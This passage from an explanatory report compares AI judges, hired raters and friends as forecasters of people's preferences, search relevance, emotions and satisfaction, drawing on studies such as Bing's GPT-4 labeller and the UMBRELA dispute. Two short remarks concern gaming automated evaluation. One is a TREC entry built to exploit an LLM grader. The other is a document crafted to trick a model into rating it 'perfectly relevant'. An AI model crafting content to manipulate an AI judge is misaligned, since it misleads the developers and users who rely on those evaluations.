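| Recommended set-up (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with explanations) | 58.1% | 55.8% |

Examples from the person whose choices were being predicted helped more than examples from somebody else, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the models had learned something about the individuals. Spoken explanations were the most useful addition, though each took around five minutes to collect, compared with less than a minute for the choice itself. The logs of screen activity took no extra effort to collect but tended to make the predictions worse.

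For both harmlessness and helpfulness, the researchers found no statistically significant advantage for language models given examples over a method that ignores the conversation and always guesses an annotator's most frequent label. On conversations where at least two of the three annotators agreed, the models averaged 49.0% accuracy for harmlessness and 52.7% for helpfulness, compared with 50.2% and 46.4% for the simpler method.

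The neutral option caused part of the difficulty. Annotators chose it 44% of the time on harmlessness and 31% on helpfulness, while AI judges without examples almost never chose it. With examples, the models chose it between 10% and 20% of the time. Some of what they learned about an annotator may therefore have been only how often that person chooses neutral.

He and colleagues emphasize the cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority. Predicting the majority's label is always wrong in these cases, and their method was right in 36.7% of them on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. But picking one of the three labels at random would be right 33.3% of the time. Their better evidence comes from the cases where a model also departed from the majority. It then chose the annotator's label over the other remaining one 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

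Nobody was asked to study an annotator's past choices and predict the next one, but the published figures do allow a rough comparison with annotators who simply give their own opinions. Annotators disagreed with the majority on 20.2% of the harmlessness judgments and 23.3% of the helpfulness judgments, again excluding conversations with a three-way split. With three annotators per conversation, this implies that any two of them agreed about 60% of the time on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness.

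A colleague's unadjusted opinion would thus have predicted an annotator's harmlessness choices about eleven points better than the average set-up did, and helpfulness choices about as well. The recommended set-up comes close to the colleague on harmlessness and may be slightly ahead on helpfulness. The comparison overstates the colleague's accuracy because it leaves out three-way splits, where no two annotators agreed. Even so, it doesn't show that these models clearly predicted individuals better than people did.

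The experiment has two further limits as evidence about chatbot users. The annotators judged replies in other people's conversations, so their labels record their own opinions rather than those of the users who had the conversations. He and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair again later. If annotators would reverse many of their own choices, even a perfect model of a person couldn't come near 100%, and 58% might be closer to the best possible result than it looks. Newer models could well do better than the ones in this test.

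A chatbot company could also learn about users from their earlier conversations, which a hired rater normally never sees. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model extract a user's lasting traits from past chats, decide which traits matter for a new request, and write an answer that takes them into account. They used real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and asked people to check each step.

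Models made errors at every step. Of the 1,225 extracted traits that annotators were unsure about, just over half were overgeneralisations from thin evidence, such as concluding that a user is learning French from one translation request. Models also marked 20% to 40% more traits as relevant than people did. People judged the personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while AI judges gave the personalised answers inflated scores. A model that had seen the condolence writer's earlier chats might choose the long note because the writer had liked detailed explanations of code.

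These results suggest that having a user's history doesn't automatically make a machine good at forecasting that user's tastes. They don't show that raters forecast better, because the WildChat users never gave their own verdicts, and annotators checked the traits and their relevance on their behalf. The annotators' agreement about the extracted traits was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31.

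### Where AI judges' tastes differ from people's

An AI judge with a good overall agreement rate can still give weight to the wrong features of an answer. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, using preferences from 102 researchers and the choices of four AI judges. They estimated how much each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning, holding the other features fixed.

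An increase of one standard deviation in the range of sources an answer drew on raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the AI judges. Greater length had no significant effect with researchers but strongly improved an answer's chances with two of the judges. More citations in total lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points with researchers and by 12.8 points with Skywork, the only one of the four judges trained specifically as a reward model. The researchers could open the cited sources but the judges could not, which may explain some of the difference. The judges also differed from one another, so the choice of judge would affect which answers win.

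The gap looks wider when AI judges are scored against readers' behaviour. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to about 26,000 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They asked AI judges to rank sets of four answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the vote ranking and 0 is no relation, Claude averaged 0.18, Llama about zero, and DeepSeek and ChatGPT slightly below zero. All four models identified the top answer less often than the 25% expected by chance.

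When the researchers asked language models to write answers that would attract more votes, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. But real answers with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal, more memorable wording and slightly less explicit reasoning. A simple statistical model that scored answers on such features and learned from readers' actual votes did better than the AI judges, reaching 0.36 on the same ranking task and finding the top answer 43.5% of the time.

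Votes are a flawed standard for scoring the judges, however. They depend on when an answer appeared and how many people saw it, so the researchers treat them as signals of engagement, not direct measures of preference. They also come from passing readers, who may not want what the person asking wanted. When 100 annotators compared ordinary AI-written answers with real ones from the same sites, they picked the AI answer as the one they would like or endorse 60.4% of the time. The judges' tendency to favor orderly explanation may therefore suit someone comparing two answers side by side better than someone scrolling through a website. The researchers also didn't have people predict the votes, so hired raters might have done just as badly.

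If a judge's bias is consistent, a developer can estimate it and subtract it. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that a judge's score $Z^l$ is a distorted version of the score $Z^h$ that people's choices imply:

$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X$$

Here $X$ lists features such as length or tone, $\gamma$ measures how much more or less weight the judge gives each feature than people do, and $\beta$ adjusts the scale. The developer first works out the judge's score from how strongly it favours each option. They then need only a small set of human labels to estimate $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and solve for the human score.

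For example, suppose the scales match and an AI judge gives the long condolence note a lead of one point, which implies that 73% of people prefer it. If the human labels show that the judge overrates the note by 1.5 points because of its length, the corrected lead is minus half a point and the forecast falls to 38%, so most people are now expected to prefer the other note.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method with six AI judges on Chatbot Arena votes and another set of human ratings. They found that it made the judges' predictions more accurate and their stated probabilities a better match for people's actual choices. They point out that a judge's preference for long answers is a problem only if people don't share it, and that removing a shared preference would make the forecasts worse. The quality of the labels also limits the correction. Using hired raters' labels would bring the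 judge closer to those raters, including any mistakes they share, whereas Chatbot Arena's votes come from the people who asked the questions.

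## Bing: predicting which results a searcher wanted

Search engine companies paid strangers to guess what people wanted long before chatbots existed. They need *relevance labels*, which record whether a page is useful for a given search, to test and tune their engines, and searchers supply too few. Microsoft, which runs Bing, collected a large set from searchers, so Thomas and colleagues could score crowd workers, Microsoft employees and GPT-4 against labels from the people who had typed the searches. The studies of chatbot answers lack this comparison.

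### Gold, silver and bronze judges

Search researchers had already asked how well one judge can stand in for another. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) divided judges into three classes. "Gold" judges had created the search topic and were experts in the task behind it. "Silver" judges were experts in the task but hadn't created the topic, and "bronze" judges had neither created the topic nor had expertise in the task. Only the gold judges gave first-party labels. The topics came from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, whose science communicators helped develop them, according to *The CSIRO Enterprise Search Test Collection*.

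The three groups often disagreed about individual documents. When the researchers replaced one group's labels with another's, the search systems' scores and rankings shifted by small but consistent amounts. Each system's score averages over many documents, so many of the disagreements cancel out. Bailey and colleagues still concluded that bronze judges might not be adequate substitutes, because using them changed how systems performed relative to one another. In a second, milder version of the abstract, on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), they wrote that bronze judges may be able to substitute, with some caution. They preferred gold judges in both versions.

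Bronze judges lack, among other things, information about what the searcher wanted. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) review a 2008 study in which non-experts' labels improved after experts wrote out what each search was for. They also cite a 2013 Google study, which found that people judging results for their own queries were more reliable than others at picking the better of two results pages.

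Sakai and colleagues then acted as gold judges themselves, labelling 10,333 pairs of topic and web page. Two bronze judges also labelled each pair. The researchers later rechecked pages that they had called irrelevant and bronze judges had called relevant, and decided that almost half were relevant. They also found that the bronze judges' motivation and training may matter more than whether a judge is gold or bronze.

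Searchers are the final authority on what they were looking for, but they can skim a page and miss the paragraph that answers their question. Relevance depends partly on what the page contains, and an attentive outsider can judge that correctly even when the searcher doesn't. This complicates the premise that a person's own judgment settles what that person prefers.

### From searchers' verdicts to a machine labeller

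Thomas and colleagues describe the traditional way to improve hired raters. A company studies searchers through interviews, feedback and clicks, then writes guidelines based on what it learns (Google's guidelines for its raters are more than 170 pages long). Trusted workers apply the guidelines to produce silver labels, and the company checks its crowd workers' labels against these. A crowd worker's label therefore depends on how several other people understood what the searcher wanted.

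Microsoft built its gold set from searchers' own labels. Employees and contractors marked results during their everyday searches, and members of the public sent in feedback. They did this at or close to the time they needed the information, with the full results page in view. Each entry contains the query, a description of what the searcher needed, details such as place and date, and at least two results that the searcher tagged as good, neutral or bad.

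Suppose a woman searches for the name of her bank because she wants to log in. She tags the bank's login page "good" and a newspaper article about its profits "neutral". The tags make one pair, in which the login page is preferred. At the time of the study, Microsoft had about 2.5 million such pairs, in about ten languages and from about fifty countries.

The same pairs can test any labeller, human or machine. The labeller scores each page for the query and gets a pair right if it scores the preferred page higher, so guessing would be right half the time. Microsoft chose the combination of language model and prompt that agreed best with the searchers' labels, then used it to label new results in bulk. Since late 2022, Microsoft has used language models, alongside expert human labellers, for most of Bing's offline metrics, which measure search quality without involving live users.

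Trained assessors still check the model's recent output by re-labelling a sample of it every week. A specialist team investigates any change in how often, or where, the assessors and the model disagree. Large changes are rare, and the team sides with the model as often as with the assessors. Microsoft also has the system label the same set of queries repeatedly. Those labels should stay the same from day to day, so a sudden change is a sign that something has broken.

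The woman looking for her bank made a navigational query, one meant to reach a particular site. A crowd worker who doesn't realize this might score the newspaper article above the login page. If all the workers make the same mistake, buying more labels won't correct it, just as it wouldn't for the raters who all overrate long notes.

The gold set exposes such shared mistakes because its correct answers come from the searcher's own tags. The same pairs would also reveal whether a model misinterprets navigational queries. Microsoft balances the set across attributes such as language, recency and authority to find the kinds of search a labeller judges badly. It can then reword the prompt and run the test again.

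### GPT-4 against crowd workers and employees

Thomas and colleagues compare four sources of labels. The baseline is typical crowd workers, who passed quality control but had little training. Microsoft had recruited and trained the best crowd workers for this kind of task and supervised them closely. A third source was employees, mainly scientists and engineers who worked on measuring search quality.

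| Labeller | Accuracy | Time to get labels | Throughput | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | hours | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | hours to days | 1/15 | 5 |
| Employees | +24% | hours to days | 1/100 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | minutes to hours | 10 | 1/20 |

The more accurate human raters cost more and took longer. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four and cost a hundredth as much as the best crowd workers.

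The table doesn't give the baseline accuracy, but its range can be estimated. If the percentages are relative differences in the share of pairs each labeller got right, typical crowd workers can't have been right more than 78% of the time, because GPT-4's accuracy, which was 28% higher, would otherwise exceed 100%. They presumably did no worse than chance, which is 50%. GPT-4's lead over them would then be large, between 14 and 22 percentage points. Its lead over the employees would be two to three points, small enough that a different group of employees or better guidelines might have closed it.

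Microsoft also retrained parts of Bing's ranker, which orders results, on labels from the model while keeping everything else constant. Thomas and colleagues say that this produced about six months' worth of improvement in relevance in a single step. If Microsoft measured relevance with labels from the same model, some of the gain could just be the ranker learning tendencies in the model's labels.

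### One model, thirty-two prompts

Thomas and colleagues ran a second experiment on public data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that NIST organises. In the 2004 collection they used, trained assessors had written the search topics and then judged documents for them, so the assessors were gold judges in Bailey and colleagues' sense. The researchers sampled 3,000 topic-document pairs and asked GPT-4 to label each one.

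They tried 32 prompts, made by switching five optional features on or off. Agreement with the assessors, measured by Cohen's kappa, ran from 0.20 for the worst prompt to 0.64 for the best.

| Feature added to the prompt | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Separate scores for topic and trustworthiness before the overall score | +0.21 |
| A note on which documents should count as relevant | +0.06 |
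| A one-line description of the need | +0.01 |
| "You are a search quality rater" | −0.04 |
| A request to simulate five judges | −0.13 |

The last two results surprised the researchers. The five simulated judges were not independent, because GPT-4 wrote their verdicts one after another in a single answer.

The researchers reworded the best prompt 42 times without changing what it asked for. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and which versions would do well could not be predicted from the wording. For comparison, Thomas and colleagues cite a study of documents from the same collection in which crowd workers reached 0.24 to 0.52 and workers in a supervised laboratory reached 0.58. Two groups of trained assessors in another study reached 0.52. Depending on the prompt, then, GPT-4 scored anywhere from slightly below the trained assessors to above every group in these studies.

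A developer who picks a prompt by instinct could end up anywhere in that range, but testing prompts on even a fairly small set of trusted labels removes most of the risk. The researchers split their 3,000 labels into random halves a thousand times, each time choosing the best prompt on one half and testing it on the other. The chosen prompt beat the plainest one every time, and the best rewording beat the original wording in 989 of the thousand splits. So 1,500 trusted labels were enough to choose a prompt that the model could then use to produce any number of further labels.

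With the best prompt, the assessors agreed with 94% of GPT-4's "relevant" labels, but two thirds of the documents in the sample were relevant by design, compared with only about 6% in the full set of TREC labels. GPT-4 wrongly labelled about a tenth of the sample's irrelevant documents as relevant. At that rate, roughly two thirds of its "relevant" labels on the full set would be wrong. Bing's test is less exposed to this problem because it is based on which of two results the searcher preferred.

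### How far the Bing result reaches

The Bing figures come from private experiments, and Thomas and colleagues say that they depend on Microsoft's own resources, contracts and training. Outsiders can't rerun the comparison without the gold set. GPT-4's figure is for the best-performing of many prompts, and reporting only the best result tends to overstate performance. With millions of pairs, chance probably adds little to the figure, but any peculiarity of the gold set could raise one prompt's score above the others.

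Some of the labels came from Microsoft staff searching for themselves. Their needs were real, so these are first-party labels, but staff may phrase queries and judge results differently from the public. If this biased the comparison, it should have favoured the employee annotators, who were partly predicting their own colleagues' judgments. Staff also reviewed the queries and pages in the gold set. If they discarded odd-looking verdicts, they removed the cases hardest for outsiders to predict.

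The entries in the gold set include descriptions of what the searcher needed. Thomas and colleagues expect a model's labels to be less accurate for queries taken from a running search engine, because those queries lack such descriptions.

The Bing researchers also call web search an easy case in some ways. GPT-4 learned from web text and was labelling web text, and the searches did not depend on personal or company information. People who type the same search probably want the same thing more often than people who ask for a condolence note. Most people who enter a bank's name, for example, want the bank's website. When such a large majority wants the same result, a forecaster who knows what such queries usually mean can do very well. Bing is good evidence that a machine can outdo hired raters when the request reveals most of what the person wants. It is much weaker evidence about cases where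 the reason for a preference is private, such as when only the user knows that the colleague receiving the condolence note hates fuss.

The researchers also worried that a search engine tuned to a model's labels would overfit, learning the model's quirks instead of what searchers want. They saw no sign of this at Bing, where the model's labels were closer to searchers' verdicts than hired raters' labels were. They expected this could change once language models play a larger part in ranking, or once people start writing web pages to suit the models.

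### The case for keeping human assessors

Other search researchers had raised this worry before the Bing results appeared. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) used an older model, GPT-3.5, to re-judge documents from a TREC track. They found that its judgments ranked search systems in much the same order as the human assessors' had. They still advised against dropping the assessors, because models may have unknown biases, models would end up grading other models, and "LLMs are not people".

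Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, objects to having a language model write the answer key for a test of search engines, because no engine can then score higher than that model. The key lists the documents that count as relevant to each topic. If it lists four and a new engine finds those four plus a fifth that is just as useful, the fifth counts as an error, and the better engine scores lower than one that returns exactly the four. In the same way, a better model released the following year will look worse than the one that wrote the key.

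Soboroff argues that labelling documents and searching for them are the same task, because both predict what is relevant. Anyone who trusted a model to produce the labels for grading search engines could simply use it as the search engine. He accepts a model as a grader if it has learned from human labels for the topics in the test, because it then has more information than the engines it is grading. Models might also be used to detect assessors' mistakes or supply rough training data.

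Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, bring data to the dispute. They were answering Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues, who had built UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Bing's labeller, and tried it on 75 entries in a 2024 TREC track. UMBRELA's ranking of the entries matched the human assessors' with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. This measure, written $\tau$, is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders is

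$$\frac{1 - \tau}{2}$$

or between 5% and 6% here. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automatic judgments could replace fully manual ones.

Clarke and Dietz reply that weak entries are easy to tell from strong ones, so including them inflates the figure. Among the top 20 entries, tau was only 0.51, which means the two rankings put about a quarter of pairs in opposite orders. Researchers who want to show progress need the ranking to be accurate among the best systems. One entry, designed to exploit the automatic scoring, used a language model's judgments to order its results. It ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors.

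They also used UMBRELA's labels to re-order every entry's results, to simulate everybody doing something similar. Tau fell to 0.63 for the top 60 systems and to −0.40 for the top five, where seven of the ten pairs were in opposite orders. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human ones.

These objections are serious when a model has the final say in a test, but they are weaker against what Microsoft did, because it scored its labeller against the verdicts of searchers who had the actual need. Soboroff grants that human labels are a ceiling too. When hired raters supply the labels, an engine that understands searchers better than the raters do will lose points where it disagrees with the raters. Judged by the searchers, GPT-4's ceiling at Bing was higher than the crowd workers'. Soboroff describes the Bing labels as about as useful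 as crowdsourced ones and no better than a trained team's, but GPT-4 ranks ahead of both crowd groups and the employees in the published table.

Clarke and Dietz argue that only humans can provide a gold standard, because only they carry out the tasks that make information useful. This is a good argument for asking the searcher, but a weaker one for asking a hired assessor who is reading somebody else's query. Sakai and colleagues note that the assessors in the TREC track that Faggioli and colleagues used were not gold judges, because the topics came from an existing collection of queries, so the experiment used one outsider's predictions as the standard for another's. Soboroff says that even a TREC assessor who wrote the topic is making a prediction of sorts, about what would go into a hypothetical report.

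In the simulation, re-ordering results with UMBRELA's labels also consistently improved the systems as judged by human assessors, although it made UMBRELA useless for measuring them. A model's labels can therefore help build a search engine even when they are unsuitable for testing it. Thomas and colleagues similarly compare training a cheaper model on GPT-4's labels to a teacher passing on knowledge, where copying the teacher may do less harm. The evidence for and against machine labels is thin at the top of the rankings, because assessors had judged only 27 queries by hand and the comparison had no error bars.

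### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) found Soboroff's ceiling in human labels too. Two further annotators per topic re-judged a TREC collection from 2019. They often disagreed with the original assessors, though the ranking of search systems stayed stable. The researchers then scored the annotators as if they were search engines, and could no longer meaningfully tell the best engines from the people. Because the judgments are ambiguous, they put a reasonable upper limit on an engine's score at about 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match with the original labels. An engine that scores higher may be learning one assessor's opinions.

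As models improved, they scored too well on Microsoft's gold set for it to distinguish between them, so the company had to build harder sets with finer distinctions. Better machine labellers thus created a need for new first-party labels, at least for a time. Thomas and colleagues note that public test collections have no equivalent mechanism for creating harder sets.

The two sides have also worked together. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) published a collection of relevance labels generated by language models. Their coauthors included Thomas and Craswell from the Bing study, as well as Clarke and Faggioli. *LLMs as Assessors* (January 2026) summarized recent research as showing that models' labels correlate strongly with trained assessors' and are generally better than crowdsourced ones. It still called heavy reliance on them risky, partly because a misleading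 document can trick a model into labeling it "perfectly relevant." One compromise it describes is to calibrate a model on a few human labels, accept its judgment where it is confident and send the remaining documents to people.

The critics and the Bing team disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both would check a model against human labels, and the open question is how many labels are needed and from whom. The labels need not come from the searcher. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (October 2026) describes a procedure in which experts such as tenured scholars and veteran journalists apply a set of editorial standards to a model's responses, and their labels become the gold set for calibrating AI judges. If the experts disagree for good reasons, a larger group of experts decides. The procedure resembles Microsoft's, but an AI judge calibrated this way forecasts the experts'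 verdicts instead of the users'.

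## Strangers' feelings: when human and machine forecasts are both poor

GPT-4 did well at Bing partly because a web search usually reveals much of what the searcher wants. A social media post may reveal far less about its author's feelings. When Li and colleagues asked language models and paid strangers to guess the emotions in other people's posts, the models did better, but neither group did well. An earlier study of conversational search, which tested only people, found that outsiders often misjudged how satisfied users were.

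### Guessing the emotions in 729 posts

In Li and colleagues' experiment at Pennsylvania State University, 123 authors submitted screenshots of 729 posts they had written in the past year. They labelled each post "neutral" or chose as many of 27 emotions as they thought it expressed. Most posts that weren't neutral got more than one emotion.

Six paid annotators then labelled each post. Three were similar to the author (same age group, gender and race) and three were dissimilar (different on at least two of these traits). The researchers gave the same screenshots and nearly the same instructions to five language models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They combined each group's labels by majority vote, so an emotion counted if at least two of a group's three annotators, or three of the five models, labelled the post with it.

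Agreement with the authors, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 across the emotions for both people and models, below the 0.6 threshold for substantial agreement. The median kappa across emotions was 0.28 for similar annotators, 0.23 for dissimilar ones and 0.32 for the models.

### Why the models scored higher

One author introduced a pet dove called Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Suppose a stranger guesses love and joy. *Precision* is the share of the stranger's labels that the author also chose, here one half. *Recall* is the share of the author's labels that the stranger found, here one third. The *F1 score* combines the two:

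$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This stranger scores 0.40. Another stranger guesses love, joy, excitement and admiration. This second stranger also has a precision of one half but identifies two of the author's three emotions, and so scores 0.57. Guessing more emotions raises F1 as long as the extra guesses are about as accurate as the others.

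Li and colleagues calculated these scores for each label and averaged them over all 28:

| Labellers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar annotators | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Dissimilar annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models were no more precise than the similar annotators. They led largely because they used more labels overall, and so matched more of the emotions the authors had named. That still takes some skill, because adding labels at random usually lowers precision. But it doesn't show that any given label from a model was more trustworthy than one from a similar annotator. In all three groups, more than 60% of the labels were ones the author hadn't chosen.

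The voting rule probably widened the gap. When annotators notice different emotions in a post, a majority vote discards most of them. The models were unanimous more often than the people, so voting would have discarded less of what they found. Individually, similar annotators found 39% of an author's emotions on average, and dissimilar ones found 35%. These averages are taken over posts instead of emotions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the table, but they suggest that people noticed more emotions than the majority vote kept.

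For at least half of the posts, the dissimilar annotators' vote included none of the emotions the author had chosen. Some of the misses were between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement. When the researchers merged the 28 labels into seven broad groups, F1 rose to 0.47 for similar annotators, 0.45 for dissimilar ones and 0.54 for the models. Even with these broad groups, annotators often chose a different kind of emotion from the author's.

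Similar annotators matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. No group was good at recognising relief, realization or neutral posts. The people who wrote the posts labelled 6.3% of them neutral, but the models' vote gave only 0.1% that label, so it misread nearly all the posts whose writers said they were expressing no emotion.

Li and colleagues also told the models each author's age group, gender and race. This improved F1 and precision by a statistically significant amount but made almost no practical difference, as the median scores stayed about the same. Human annotators benefited slightly more from sharing those traits with the author, perhaps because people of similar age and background also share habits of expression that a few words in a prompt don't convey.

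### How far to trust the authors' labels

The authors' labels are a less reliable standard than a user's choice between two drafts. The survey asked which emotions a post *expressed*, and an author can feel something without expressing it. Two people may also give the same feeling different names. Some posts were months old, and the authors labelled them only once, so nobody knows how often they would have chosen the same labels again.

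The researchers flagged 9.2% of the authors' labels as spurious, meaning that nothing in the post could reasonably justify them. They kept these labels because an outsider can't verify what an author felt. Some may have been careless clicks, which would have lowered everyone's scores, but there are too few to account for most of the errors.

Predicting a preference between outputs is also a different task from identifying an emotion. Someone guessing at random which of two condolence notes a user would choose has a 50% chance of being right, whereas someone labelling a post must decide which of 28 labels apply. A low F1 score on emotions therefore doesn't imply an equally poor forecast of which note the user would pick. Even a perfect reading of the user's grief wouldn't reveal whether they wanted a short note or a long one.

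### Outsiders' guesses about satisfaction

Satisfaction with an answer is closer to a preference. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) had 51 people at a Chinese university ask questions they really wanted answered. Another 25 people acted as the search system, looking up information and replying in a chat window. After each of the 1,131 conversations, the user rated every answer and then the whole conversation on a scale from 0 to 4.

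Nine outside assessors, working in groups of three, read whole conversations and tried to rate them as the user would. When a group disagreed, the researchers had its members reconsider in stages. The assessors first learned only that they disagreed, then saw one another's ratings, and finally discussed the case. Separately, one researcher read the assessors' written reasons and settled on a rating.

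| Basis for the rating | Agreement among assessors (kappa) | Same rating as the user | Same rating, top two grades merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | −0.13 | 33% | 62% |
| Told that they disagreed | 0.18 | 31% | 62% |
| Saw one another's ratings | 0.40 | 36% | 64% |
| Discussed the case | 0.96 | 35% | 63% |
| Researcher decided from their reasons | – | 38% | 66% |

The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. The percentages seem to cover only the conversations that assessors disagreed about, because other figures in the paper imply overall agreement with users above 40%.

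After discussion, the assessors' agreement with one another rose from worse than chance to near-unanimity, but they were hardly any better at matching the user. They had learned a great deal about one another's opinions without learning anything new about the user. A company that checked only whether its raters agreed would have wrongly concluded that quality had improved dramatically.

Chu and colleagues also examined pairs of conversations that the same user had rated differently, which is close to a preference label. The assessors ranked 71% to 77% of these pairs in the same order as the user before discussion and 71% to 72% afterward, depending on how the researchers combined their votes. In a separate test, assessors had to identify which of two conversations had satisfied the user, and discussion raised their accuracy from 65% to 69%.

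The users' own ratings of individual answers were far more informative. The median of these ratings identified the satisfying conversation 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the assessors' answer ratings. Users had rated the answers just before rating the whole conversation, which probably made the two more consistent. Still, adding data on when users carried on or ended the conversation raised the accuracy of forecasts based on the assessors' ratings to 70%, so the users' behaviour provided information that the assessors had missed.

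The researchers examined 33 conversations where the user's and the assessors' ratings were at least two grades apart. In 29 of them, the user was less satisfied than the assessors. The most common complaint was that answers were too short, although some users found them too long. Others objected to slow replies, which the assessors did not experience because they read the finished conversations.

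This study shows that outsiders can misjudge a user's satisfaction even when they see the entire exchange, try to take the user's point of view and discuss their disagreements. No machine took part, so the study can't show whether a model would have judged better.

### Tests with newer models

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of more recent models on emotions. Its 1,000 accounts of emotional events average about 95 words and come from people who also labelled their own feelings. Five observers labelled each of 500 accounts. The scores below are F1 averages over accounts, with the observers' scores averaged individually instead of taken from a vote.

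| Labeller | Negative emotions | Positive emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The models did better than people on negative emotions and worse on positive ones. They often failed to detect hope or gratitude, so the earlier models' advantage in recall did not carry over to these feelings. The result for positive emotions also depends on the scoring. When Sun and colleagues averaged over emotions instead of accounts, as in the Penn State experiment, both models scored slightly higher than people.

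These scores are higher than those for the social media posts, but the task was easier. There were only ten positive and ten negative categories. An AI interviewer had also asked each writer how the event left them feeling, and GPT-4o assembled the accounts from the writers' answers, so some accounts may have stated the emotion outright. Having GPT-4o assemble the accounts may also have made them easier for other models to interpret.

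The models did not get better at naming a person's feelings when Sun and colleagues had them first write out how the person had probably seen the situation. On negative emotions, GPT-5.2's score fell by about 0.10 and Claude's by about 0.06. The models' explanations tended to use exaggerated emotional language, which may have made their answers less accurate.

Speech provides more clues than text, but strangers can still misread it. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models on recordings whose speakers had rated how positive and how excited they felt. Agreement with the speakers' ratings was scored on a measure where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 means no relation. In a set of unscripted monologues, outside listeners' average ratings scored 0.35 for how positive a speaker felt, and the best model scored 0.34. For excitement, the listeners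 scored −0.18 and no model scored above 0.13.

People did much better on acted conversations, where the speakers had rated themselves after watching the recordings. Observers scored 0.78 for positive feeling, and the best model scored 0.42. Seeing themselves from the outside may have brought the speakers' ratings closer to an observer's. The models in this study included two open language models but none of the leading commercial systems.

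In customer service, a wrong guess about a customer's feelings may mean missing a complaint. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' reports of their own emotions with labels from three outside annotators. The annotators read some messages as neutral that customers had marked as annoyed.

### The better forecaster and the good enough one

Even when a model is the best forecaster available, it can be too inaccurate to stand in for the person. In the Penn State experiment, the models beat the annotators but missed about half of the emotions that authors named. A company that had been paying annotators for this task would have good reason to switch to the models, but one building a chatbot to comfort distressed users would have good reason to trust neither. It might ask the users how they feel, although their answers can mislead too.

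How accurate a forecast has to be depends on what the buyer does with it. Suppose 70% of users prefer system A to system B, and a forecaster predicts each user's choice correctly 60% of the time. If the forecaster is equally accurate for both groups, its forecasts will favour A in 54% of cases (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Over 10,000 users, that margin is enough to show which system is more popular. But a developer who used the same forecasts to choose a system for each user would choose wrongly for four users in ten.

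Even the comparison between systems can fail if the forecaster's errors tend to favour one of them. Suppose B writes longer answers and the forecaster overrates length. The forecaster is right about only 50% of the users who prefer A, but about 83% of those who prefer B. Its overall accuracy is still 60%, but now only 40% of its forecasts favour A, so the developer picks B, the less popular system. A buyer therefore can't judge from accuracy alone whether a forecaster is good enough, even for comparing systems.

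A buyer may be able to use weak forecasters selectively, by relying on their ratings when they agree. When all three of Chu and colleagues' assessors independently gave the same rating, the user agreed 91% of the time, counting the top two grades as one. When only two agreed, the user sided with them 68% of the time. Some of this agreement may be due to chance, since chance agreement is high whenever most users are satisfied.

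El-Tawil and colleagues found a similar pattern in the unscripted monologues. A language model scored 0.8 on how positive the speaker felt for the monologues that seemed to matter most to the speaker, but close to zero for those that seemed to matter little. The same model had rated how much each monologue mattered, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those ratings for obvious errors, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, a company could use the model's forecasts for the clearest cases and ask the speakers about the rest.

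## Friends and next of kin: forecasting jokes and medical wishes

The annotators who misread social media posts and the assessors who misjudged users' satisfaction did not know the people they were judging. A friend knows things that a post or a chat log leaves out, such as a colleague's dislike of fuss. Researchers have compared such knowledge with statistics for predicting which jokes people will find funny and which treatments they would want if they were too ill to choose.

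### Jokes at a museum

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared people's predictions of which jokes someone would like with those of a *recommender system*, a program that predicts what someone will like from data on what people have liked before. They chose humour because they thought it gave human forecasters many advantages, but the recommender did better than strangers, friends and family members.

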